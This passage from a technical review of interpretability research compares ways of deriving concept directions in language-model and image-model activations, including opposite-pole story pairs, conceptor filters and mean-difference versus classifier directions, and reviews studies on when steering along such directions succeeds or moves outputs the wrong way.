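The choice of opposite also affects the direction. In the example, comparing calm with anger gives (6, −6), which weights pleasantness and agitation equally. But readers can see this choice in the label "calm against anger", whereas they can't tell from "calm" alone which emotions were in the average.

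### Stories with two poles

Scherbakov and colleagues therefore define each direction by a concept and its "antagonist". They chose 1,036 pairs related to AI safety, such as genuine goal pursuit and reward hacking (exploiting the reward system without achieving the goal). The only human input for each pair was a one- or two-sentence description of the contrast, which they wrote with help from language models.

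Two language models then wrote the stories. For each pair, they generated a setup and wrote one story from it for each pole, so both stories have the same characters and situation. With five languages, ten genres and ten setups, this gave 1,000 stories per pole and about two million in total, for roughly $500. Scherbakov and colleagues ran the stories through six models with 8–9 billion parameters each, skipped the first 50 tokens of each story, averaged the activations over the remaining tokens and computed the difference between the two poles' means.

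Getting a stable direction took far more stories than getting one that classified well. With eight stories per pole, the median area under the ROC curve on new stories was already 0.81 to 0.93, depending on the model, but two directions computed from separate sets of eight had a cosine similarity of only 0.39 to 0.47. With 500 stories per pole, the similarity between separate estimates rose above 0.99. The directions also depended on which generator wrote the stories. Directions from one generator's stories classified the other's almost perfectly, but the two generators' directions had a similarity of only about 0.87.

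Many of the directions lie close together. In Qwen3-8B, the nearest neighbours of warmth against coldness include empathy against indifference, with a cosine similarity of 0.94, emotional availability against withdrawal (0.89) and care against harm (0.85). The median similarity of warmth against coldness to all the other directions is 0.16. Scherbakov and colleagues checked whether the close neighbours were just noisy estimates of one direction, and found that every concept's separation from its nearest neighbour was more than 2.4 times the estimated error in the direction. Warmth and empathy are therefore distinguishable in the model, but a text that scores high on one will usually score high on the other.

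Comparing a concept with a named opposite doesn't remove general pleasantness either, because many of the pairs have a good pole and a bad one, such as collaboration and sabotage. In Qwen3-8B, the largest axis shared by the 1,036 directions runs from good to bad and accounts for 23.8% of their total squared length. In the example above, comparing calm with anxiety instead of with all other emotions only reduces this component, from 5 against 2 to 3 against 6.

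Texts for the two poles also tend to contain different words. "Sorry" appears in 39 of 200 English stories about admitting an error and in none of the 200 about hiding one. For half of the pairs, a simple classifier using only word and phrase frequencies distinguished the poles with an area under the curve of at least 0.986. To test whether the directions depended on a few such words, Scherbakov and colleagues took ten pairs and replaced the 60 most distinctive words of each with fillers such as "thing" and "place". Eight of the ten recomputed directions had a similarity of 0.94 to 0.98 with the originals. The lowest, 0.78, was for a pair about utilitarian choices. Most of these directions don't depend on a handful of words, but they could still reflect broader differences in vocabulary or style.

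The researchers computed the directions from synthetic stories, then tested them on real text by searching 128,000 chat exchanges and 128,000 web passages for activations with a high cosine similarity to each direction. Another language model, gpt-oss-120b, judged whether the highest-scoring words in the top 128 texts for each pole expressed that pole. It accepted at least one example for every pair and at least 16 for nearly all of them, but rejected roughly half of the candidates. High scores help find possible examples, but someone still has to read the text to confirm them.

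The researchers also steered three of the models by adding each direction or its reverse while the model answered neutral prompts. The judge rated the answers from 0 to 2 on whether they expressed the concept, stayed on the subject and read fluently. The harmonic mean of these ratings averaged 1.18 to 1.27 at each model's best setting. At the highest strength in Qwen3-8B, 47% of answers became repetitive when steering towards the antagonist, compared with 17% when steering towards the concept.

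These tests show that directions with named opposites work on a large scale. They don't include directions computed relative to many other concepts, so the only arguments against that method are still the ones about calm and about independently written stories.

### Conceptors are filters, not directions

Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues compare opposite poles with neutral text directly, but they mainly study conceptors rather than single vectors. A conceptor is a matrix that filters an activation, keeping some of its components almost intact and shrinking others. To fit one, the analyst subtracts a reference point c from each activation h_i, which gives x_i = h_i − c, and finds the matrix C that minimises

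(1/n) Σ_i |x_i − Cx_i|² + λ|C|².

The first term favours a filter that reproduces the examples, and the second penalises a large matrix. The solution is

C = R(R + λI)⁻¹, where R = (1/n) Σ_i x_i x_iᵀ and I is the identity matrix.

The filter multiplies an activation's component along each principal axis by r/(r + λ), where r is the variance of the examples along that axis. With λ = 1, it keeps 90% of the component where the variance is 9 and 9% where the variance is 0.1.

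A conceptor differs from a relative direction in two ways. It has no sign, so pooling positive and negative texts produces the same matrix regardless of their order. It also keeps any large variation among the examples, which may include topic and wording as well as sentiment.

Triangular comparisons of averages don't describe such a filter, so Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues derive an exact formula for what pooling two poles contributes. Let R₊ and R₋ be the covariances within the poles, p and q the poles' weights, which add up to 1, and δ = μ₊ − μ₋. With the pooled average as the reference point, the covariance of all the examples is

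R_pool = R_w + pq δδᵀ, where R_w = pR₊ + qR₋.

The filter fitted to this covariance is the sum of three parts:

- **The average pole filter**, which is p times the filter for the positive pole plus q times the filter for the negative pole, each centred on its own mean.
- **The mean-separation update**, which comes from the distance between the poles. It acts along a single direction, (R_w + λI)⁻¹δ, which is the regularised form of Fisher's discriminant.
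- **The covariance-shape update**, which comes from differences in how the examples vary within each pole. It is zero only if R₊ = R₋.

A one-dimensional example shows how the parts add up. Suppose two equally weighted poles have internal variances of 1 and 3 and means that are 4 apart, and λ = 2. The separate filters are 1/3 and 3/5, which average 0.467. The filter for the average variance, 2, is 0.5, so the shape update is 0.033. The distance between the means adds 4 to the variance, which raises the filter to 6/8 = 0.75, so the mean-separation update is 0.25.

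### How well do the filters preserve new contrasts?

The experiments cover five language models with 2 to 9 billion parameters and three attributes: sentiment, political leaning or stance, and expressions of depression. For the main test, the researchers left out one group of texts at a time, such as reviews from one website, tweets on one political topic or sentences about one symptom. They fitted the filters to the other groups and applied them to the difference of means in the group left out. The error is |Cδ − δ|²/|δ|², which is zero if the filter leaves the contrast unchanged. These are the errors for a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B:

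| Filter | Sentiment | Political stance | Depression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average pole filter | 0.249 | 0.209 | 0.327 |
| With mean-separation update | 0.147 | 0.207 | 0.253 |
| With covariance-shape update | 0.168 | 0.179 | 0.230 |
| With both | 0.098 | 0.177 | 0.173 |

The full filter had the lowest error in every setting, but both updates make the filter let more through, and a filter that let everything through unchanged would have no error. When Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues scaled the filters to the same total gain, the full filter had lower error in 137 comparisons and higher error in 133. Better evidence for the full filter comes from a test that kept only each filter's 20 strongest directions, all at full strength. The full filter's directions preserved more of the new contrast in 251 of 270 comparisons.

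Much of the benefit of a second pole comes from the choice of centre, the point from which the fit measures differences. In Gemma-2-2B, 20 directions fitted to both poles captured 75.5% of the squared length of new sentiment contrasts, while directions fitted to positive or negative texts alone captured 52.3% and 48.4%. Each single-pole fit used that pole's own average as the centre, which removes the distance between the poles. When all the fits used the same centre, the single-pole fits captured 78.1% and 80.2%, slightly more than the fit to both poles.

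One direction was usually enough to tell the poles apart. In 25 of 30 settings, a classifier that used only the mean-separation component was more accurate than one that used the pooled filter's 20 leading directions, and the two tied in two other settings. The extra directions preserve variation within each pole, which isn't needed for classification.

### Why a neutral comparison can look more consistent

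Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues then kept the target texts the same and changed the comparison set. They measured how much of a new topic's contrast remained after projection onto a single mean-difference direction, and how much remained after applying a conceptor with ten directions. They also used each comparison set to define the new topic's contrast. The percentages below are for Llama-3.1-8B.

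| Target | Comparison | One direction | Ten-direction conceptor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive sentiment | Negative sentiment | 24.4 | 26.0 |
| Positive sentiment | Neutral description | 52.6 | 62.8 |
| Positive sentiment | No strong feelings | 87.7 | 88.7 |
| Left-leaning policy | Right-leaning policy | 14.4 | 28.1 |
| Left-leaning policy | Neutral description | 62.3 | 76.9 |
| Left-leaning policy | Undecided | 58.2 | 73.6 |
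| Depression | Flourishing | 23.1 | 66.9 |
| Depression | Ordinary functioning | 34.6 | 68.3 |
| Depression | Explicit absence | 80.3 | 84.0 |

The figure for one direction is the squared cosine similarity between the fitted direction and the new one, so the cosine is about 0.90 for depression against explicit absence but only 0.48 for depression against flourishing. Across the five models and three attributes, contrasting with the opposite pole gave the least consistent single direction in 12 of 15 cases.

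The apparent advantage of neutral comparisons could also come from how the sentences are worded. A typical symptom sentence is "My usual hobbies have lost all their appeal", and the sentence stating its absence is "My usual hobbies have not lost their ordinary appeal." If most of the absence sentences contain a negation, the difference between the sets includes "not" for every topic, and the resulting direction carries over well to new topics whether or not it represents depression. Similarly, sentences that report no strong feelings differ from enthusiastic ones in the same way whether they are about a film or a restaurant.

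Sentences from opposite poles share more of their form, so the remaining differences depend on the topic. Left-leaning and right-leaning sentences about health insurance differ over public and private coverage, and this contrast may not resemble the one for another policy. Noise probably lowers the figures too, since each new contrast for sentiment comes from a single topic with one sentence on each side. Consistency across topics is useful, but it doesn't show which comparison has the intended meaning.

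The conceptor results help separate two kinds of inconsistency. For depression against flourishing, ten directions preserved 66.9% of the new contrast, so the differences for separate symptoms vary, but largely within a small set of shared directions. For sentiment, extra directions hardly helped. In OLMo-3-7B, the conceptor preserved only 3.7% of the positive–negative contrast, compared with 19.0% for the single direction.

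Comparing depression with flourishing also brings in sentiment, since a flourishing person describes hobbies with delight. In each model, the top 20 directions for depression and for sentiment overlapped by 22–33%, where 100% means identical sets. Each set overlapped with the directions for political leaning by only 4–18%. An analyst who wants a direction for depression rather than for unhappy language in general therefore has good reason to compare depression with ordinary functioning instead.

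### Strengthening both poles

The case for opposites is clearest when the aim is to make positive texts more positive and negative texts more negative. Adding one fixed vector to every activation can't do both, at least as measured by a linear classifier, because it changes every text's score by the same amount. Amplification instead moves each activation away from a centre c by adding a multiple of its filtered distance from c.

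In the first invented example, positive reviews were at (1, 2), negative reviews at (−1, 2) and neutral descriptions at (0, 0). The centre of the bipolar comparison is (0, 2), midway between the positive and negative reviews, so amplifying along the bipolar direction pushes positive reviews to the right and negative reviews to the left, as intended. The centre of the unipolar comparison is (0.5, 1), midway between the positive reviews and the neutral descriptions. Both positive and negative reviews lie on the positive side of this centre along the direction (1, 2), so amplification pushes both towards positive sentiment.

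Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues found a similar pattern. They trained a linear classifier to distinguish the poles and measured how much each method strengthened the evidence for a text's own pole. All the methods moved the activations by the same typical distance. The table gives the average change for the positive pole, then for its opposite.

| Method | Fitted with opposite texts | Fitted with neutral texts |
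|---|---|---|
| Fixed addition | +0.294, −0.294 | +0.055, −0.055 |
| Amplification along one direction | +0.134, +0.145 | +0.042, −0.024 |
| Amplification with a 20-direction conceptor | +0.030, +0.032 | +0.018, −0.008 |

With opposite texts as the contrast, amplification with either a single direction or a conceptor strengthened both poles in all 30 conditions. With neutral texts, the single direction did so in 4 conditions and the conceptor in 7. The 30 conditions are 15 combinations of model and attribute, each tested with two ways of setting the strength, so they provide less evidence than 30 separate combinations would. The test's design also favours opposite texts, because the classifier measures evidence for one pole against the other.

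Adding negative texts to the positive ones doesn't fix the comparison with neutral text. When the researchers pooled texts from both poles and compared them with neutral texts, amplifying the resulting direction didn't strengthen both poles in any of the 30 conditions. In the example, that direction runs from (0, 0) to (0, 2), so it represents having an opinion but not whether the opinion is positive or negative.

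The single bipolar direction had about four times the average effect of the conceptor, but it was less reliable. In separate tests on held-out texts, it strengthened both poles in 38 of 60 cases, compared with 56 for the conceptor. Which method worked better depended on how much of the variation along the line between the poles came from the distance between them. When that distance accounted for at least half of the variation, the single direction gave the better result for the weaker pole in all 25 cases. When variation within the poles accounted for more than half, the conceptor did better in 26 of 35 cases.

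The researchers also tested generated text, using only methods fitted to both poles. A language model judged whether each answer expressed the input's own pole more strongly than an unsteered answer did. The full conceptor won 47% of these comparisons and a version with one direction won 50%, while the three methods based on averages won only 12–14%. Asking in the prompt for stronger expression, without changing any activations, won 74%.

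## Does a direction that separates two concepts also steer the model?

A direction that separates two concepts does not necessarily steer the model. A relative direction v(C,D) can separate examples of C from examples of D without matching how an activation changes when C replaces D. Even a direction that matches this change may have no effect on the output. In language models, steering tends to work better when the activations for C and D are far apart compared with their spread, but it still shifts the output the wrong way for some inputs.

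### Separating, encoding and steering

In the earlier example, a layer has one coordinate for how brown the hair looks and one for how warm the lighting is. If warm light of strength w adds w to both, a photograph of black hair is at (w, w) and one of brown hair is at (1 + w, w). Subtracting the second coordinate from the first gives 0 for black hair and 1 for brown in any light, so the direction (1, −1) separates the colours perfectly. But changing the hair in one photograph from black to brown would move the activation by (1, 0), which is 45 degrees away from (1, −1).

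The effect of moving along a direction on a class's logit depends on the logit's gradient. If the gradient is (1, 1), moving along (1, −1) leaves the logit unchanged, although this direction separates the colours perfectly. Moving along (1, 0) raises the logit by 1. If the gradient is (0, 1), the later layers don't use hair colour for this class, so moving along (1, 0) leaves the logit unchanged, although this is exactly the direction in which the layer encodes the difference between the colours.

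A direction that steers well need not encode the contrast either. The logit's own gradient is one example.

### Classifiers separate better, averages align better

In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) compared directions against a known change in the activations. They call a classifier's normal vector a "filter" and the difference of means a "pattern".

They needed images in which they controlled the concept, so they prepared three collections:

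- **Skin lesions:** they printed a timestamp on 1% of the melanoma images.
- **X-rays of children's hands:** they brightened 20% of the images in one of five age groups.
- **Artificial birds:** one part, such as the wings or the beak, defined each of ten classes, and the other parts varied at random.

This let them produce the same image with and without the concept. Since nothing else changes, the difference between the two activations gives the true direction for that image. For the birds, the image "without" the concept has a randomly chosen version of the same part, so these pairs compare one kind of wing or beak with others, much as a relative direction does.

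Pahde and colleagues measured the average cosine similarity between each concept vector and these true directions at all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16, an image classifier. The difference of means aligned better with the true directions at every layer and in all three collections, but the support vector machine was better at separating images with the concept from images without it.

The reason is noise that both sets share, such as the lighting in the hair example. This noise cancels in the difference of means, but a classifier's normal tilts to correct for it, as Fisher's formula shows.

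The scale of the neurons also affects the directions these methods find. Suppose two neurons each differ by 1 between C and D and have independent noise of equal size. Both methods give (1, 1). Multiplying the first neuron's values by 10 changes the difference of means to (10, 1). Fisher's method now gives (0.1, 1), because the first neuron needs a smaller weight to make the same contribution to the score. The two directions are 79 degrees apart, although the layer still contains the same information. Pahde and colleagues found that rescaling the neurons before training improved the classifiers' alignment, but the difference of means still did better.

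The alignment test favours the difference of means because, when researchers add a concept to randomly chosen images, the difference of means equals the average paired difference apart from sampling error. In ordinary photographs, confounds such as gender or background can break this equality. The experiment shows that a classifier can separate two sets well and still fail to find a known direction, but it doesn't show that subtracting the means finds the right direction in an uncontrolled collection of images.

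Better alignment did help the researchers make a network rely less on an artefact, a timestamp. They retrained the network with a penalty on the squared sensitivity, (∇h_k(a) · v)², so that its output would respond less to changes along v. They then used an attribution method to measure the timestamp's share of the relevance for the prediction. In VGG16, this share fell from 0.62 to 0.26 when v was the difference of means, but only to between 0.54 and 0.60 when v came from four kinds of classifier.

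In another network, ResNet18, correcting with the difference of means raised accuracy on images with timestamps from 0.54 to 0.73 but lowered accuracy on clean images from 0.84 to 0.76. Pahde and colleagues also say that a classifier may be better for deciding whether an image shows a concept, since that task depends on separation.

### Validity and plausibility

A direction that separates two classes and steers the model between them can also change the model's judgement about something else. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* gives an example from syllogisms, which are arguments with two premises and a conclusion. An argument is valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, even if the premises are false. In the study, a conclusion is plausible if it is true in the real world. For example, "All canines are cats; all canines are dogs; so some dogs are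 cats" is valid, but its conclusion is implausible.

People tend to accept an argument more readily when they believe its conclusion, and language models have a similar bias, known as a content effect. The researchers tested ten models on 1,280 syllogisms. These are the accuracies for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct when it answered without writing out its reasoning:

| Argument | Plausible conclusion | Implausible conclusion |
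|---|---|---|
| Valid | 100% | 61% |
| Invalid | 67.5% | 98% |

The content effect is the average of the two gaps, 39 and 31 percentage points, which is about 0.35.

The validity direction is the difference between the model's mean activations on arguments it labelled valid and on those it labelled invalid, measured just before its answer. The plausibility direction comes from a separate task, in which the model labelled the conclusions alone as true or false. Adding or subtracting either vector reversed almost all of the model's answers on that vector's own task at late layers, but almost none at early layers.

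In Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and Qwen3-14B, the validity and plausibility directions had an average cosine similarity of about 0.5 to 0.6 at the layers where steering worked well. The validity direction's similarity to the directions for two control contrasts (harmless versus harmful requests, and broader versus narrower categories) was only −0.17 to 0.13. Steering along the plausibility direction also reversed many validity judgements at some late layers, and steering along the validity direction reversed many plausibility judgements.

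If two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.6, moving an activation 10 units along one also moves it 6 units along the other. Adding the validity vector may therefore also make the model more likely to accept a false statement.

Part of the similarity may arise because the researchers defined the classes by the model's own labels. If the four groups in the table are equally large, the content effect means that 68% of the arguments that Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct labels valid have plausible conclusions, compared with 33% of those it labels invalid. The validity direction then includes about 0.35 times the difference between plausible and implausible arguments, just as the hair-colour direction included gender when the two sets had different shares of women.

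This complicates the study's finding that, across 57 combinations of models and prompts, a 0.1 higher similarity between the directions was associated with a content effect about 0.056 higher. The researchers take this as evidence that overlapping representations help explain the content effect, but a stronger content effect would also make the measured directions more similar. Balancing plausible and implausible conclusions within each predicted class would remove this problem.

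The steering result is harder to explain this way, because the plausibility vector comes from single statements, not arguments. But both vectors may partly represent an approving answer, since the model is about to write "valid" or "true". The controls show that not every pair of binary judgements overlaps, though neither control involves judging whether something is correct.

The size of the bias depends on more than the overlap between the two directions. When Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct wrote out its reasoning before answering, its content effect fell from 0.348 to 0.096. But across the models, the similarity between the two directions did not differ significantly with or without written reasoning.

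The researchers also reduced the bias with a contrast between the two tasks. They subtracted the average activation over all plausibility prompts from the average over all validity prompts, and added 1.5 times the difference while the model judged arguments. At layer 43 of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, this lowered the content effect to 0.072 and barely changed accuracy, which went from 81.6% to 82.2%. They chose this layer for its good accuracy and low content effect, so the result may be somewhat optimistic.

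### Why steering sometimes goes the wrong way

Much of the early work on steering reported average effects, which can hide failures on single inputs. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) measured both average effects and effects on single inputs. They used multiple-choice questions from 40 datasets, most of which covered a single trait or behaviour. For each question, they subtracted the logit of the answer without the trait from the logit of the answer with it. They measured this difference while adding the steering vector with multipliers from −1.5 to 1.5, then fitted a line to the difference against the multiplier. They call the slope steerability.

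In several datasets, almost half of the inputs had a negative slope, meaning that the vector pushed the model away from the desired answer. Tan and colleagues had randomised the answer letters to keep them out of the vector, but the model was still easier to steer in some datasets when the desired answer was A, and in others when it was B. Removing a confound from a direction therefore doesn't guarantee that the direction steers equally well for every value of that confound in the input.

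In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) asked whether the training activations could predict these failures. They computed steering vectors for 36 datasets, using 250 pairs for each, and tested them on 500 other prompts in Llama-2-7B-Chat. Steering moved about a third of all the prompts the wrong way, ranging from 3% to 50% across datasets.

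They tried two predictors. Directional agreement is the average cosine similarity between each pair's difference and the steering vector. The discriminability index measures separation along that vector:

d′ = |m_C − m_D| / √(½(s_C² + s_D²)),

where m_C and m_D are the average projections of the two sets, and s_C and s_D are their standard deviations. If the averages are 2 apart and both standard deviations are 1, d′ is 2. Datasets with higher agreement or higher d′ had larger steering effects and fewer inputs that moved the wrong way.

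In the most steerable datasets in Braun's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, the difference for a typical pair was about twice as long as the average of all the differences. In the least steerable ones, it was more than four times as long, because differences in conflicting directions partly cancelled. If all the differences have the same length, their average cosine with the average difference is one divided by this ratio, or about 0.5 for the most steerable datasets and below 0.25 for the least.

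More examples would probably not have helped much, because for most datasets a vector from 150 pairs already had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the vector from 500 pairs. A precisely estimated direction can therefore still steer badly.

Vector length may explain part of the link between agreement and effect size. When the differences cancel, the vector is shorter, so adding it once has a smaller effect. Scaling all the vectors to the same length would show how much of the link remains. Length is less likely to explain the inputs that move the wrong way, because for small steps it changes the size of the effect but not its sign.

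The thesis also shows why a good classifier is a poor test of steering. In a dataset that was hard to steer, the two sets of activations overlapped along the difference of means, but Fisher's method separated all the training activations, as Cover's theorem suggests for 1,000 activations in 4,096 dimensions. Adding the steering vector lined up the negative activations with the positive ones along the classifier's direction. This always happens, because adding μ_C − μ_D to every example of D moves their average to the average of C. The classifier may then classify these examples as C even if the model's answer hasn't changed.

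### How well separation predicts steering

Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, extended this work to six models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and 38 multiple-choice datasets about personas, truthfulness and safety. Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio,

|μ_C − μ_D|² / (tr S_C + tr S_D),

which is half the square of Henry's measure of separation from earlier. They computed it on half of each dataset and measured steerability on the other half. The table shows its correlation with steerability, along with those of three other measures. Manifold capacity is higher when the two sets stay separable after projection onto fewer random dimensions. Intrinsic dimension estimates how many dimensions the pairwise differences occupy.

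| Measure | Range across six models | Controlling for dataset | Controlling for layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal-to-noise ratio | 0.69–0.82 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Directional agreement | 0.63–0.82 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Manifold capacity | 0.47–0.76 | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| Intrinsic dimension | 0.16–0.39 | 0.33 | 0.07 |

Across all the models, the signal-to-noise ratio correlated with steerability at 0.76, which corresponds to about 58% of the variance. The ratio is therefore useful for deciding which directions to test first, but it doesn't predict steerability well enough to replace testing. Manifold capacity, which is closer to linear separability, predicted steering less well. This suggests that the size of the gap between the sets relative to their spread matters more than whether a hyperplane can separate them.

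Bhattarai and Alhanai also created artificial activations by adding a known concept direction to a random selection of other features. The signal-to-noise ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the cosine between the difference of means and the true direction. Its correlation was weaker with the number of other active features (−0.33) and about zero with the greatest overlap between features. They conclude that separation may predict steering because it indicates how closely the difference of means matches the true direction.

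This explanation is plausible but incomplete. The artificial data have no output to steer, so they connect separation only with encoding. The experiments on real models connect separation with steering, but the true direction in those models is unknown. Bhattarai and Alhanai acknowledge that another factor could cause both good recovery and good steering.

### A concept can be present without affecting the answer

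*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) looks at what the rest of the model can do with a direction. The study uses the logit lens, which applies the model's final output calculation to an activation from an earlier layer. Billa counts a concept as accessible at that layer if the highest-scoring word is the correct answer, such as "Thursday" for the prompt "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday,".

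Each steering vector was the average activation for prompts with a chosen answer minus the average for prompts with other answers. In the middle layers of Gemma-2-2B, a small trained network could often recover the right answer from the activations, but the logit lens could not, and steering had no effect. Steering worked only in later layers, where the logit lens also found the answer.

Across 24 matched contrasts in five models, the highest logit lens accuracy and the largest steering effect had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91. In Llama-3.1-8B, steering raised the probability of the target answer by up to 0.77 for a contrast between continents, but typically by less than 0.01 for contrasts between odd and even numbers.

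The prediction depends on comparing similar tasks. Across five less uniform types of question, such as arithmetic and analogies, the correlation was only 0.18 and not significant. The logit lens and the experiment also both concern the score of a single next word, so the lens's success may not carry over to traits such as honesty, which affect whole answers.

Billa describes concepts as nonlinearly encoded when the trained network can recover them but the logit lens can't. The test doesn't establish this, because the activations could contain a concept along a linear direction that the final output calculation doesn't use. A linear classifier tested on new examples would distinguish these cases.

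### How to test each claim

An analyst can use held-out examples to check whether a direction separates C from D, but needs paired edits to test whether it matches the model's encoding of the difference. For hair colour, the analyst could recolour photographs so that each person appears once with brown hair and once with black, then compare the direction with the change in activations between the two versions. Half of the original photographs should show brown hair and half black, so that any trace left by the editing software averages out.

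A good direction can have a cosine similarity well below 1, since the edits may not all move activations the same way. A useful reference is the average cosine similarity between each edit's change in activations and the mean change from the other edits. If that average is 0.5, a direction that scores 0.48 is nearly as good as any single vector is likely to be.

To test steering, the analyst should add the direction to examples of D and subtract it from examples of C, at several strengths, and record the logits for C and D separately. The difference between the two logits, which Tan and colleagues and Braun and colleagues used, can rise even when C becomes less likely. Suppose the logits for "brown", "black" and "grey" are 2, 2 and 0 before steering and 1, −1 and 3 afterwards. The difference between "brown" and "black" rises from 0 to 2, but the probability of "brown" falls from 47% to 12%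 because "grey" now has the highest logit.

Researchers should also report the share of inputs that move the wrong way alongside the average. If 65% of inputs gain 2 and 35% lose 1, the average gain is 0.95, even though steering fails on more than a third of the inputs.

Steering can also change unrelated outputs, so this effect needs its own measurement. Billa used 50 unrelated prompts and divided the rise in the target answer's probability by the change in the model's predictions on those prompts. For sequences such as the days of the week, this ratio was 1.31 at layer 24 of Gemma-2-2B and 0.000 at layer 13. The ratio can be high despite a large side effect if the benefit is also large, so the two numbers are more informative separately. Adding any sufficiently large vector can change an answer, so random vectors of the same length provide a baseline.
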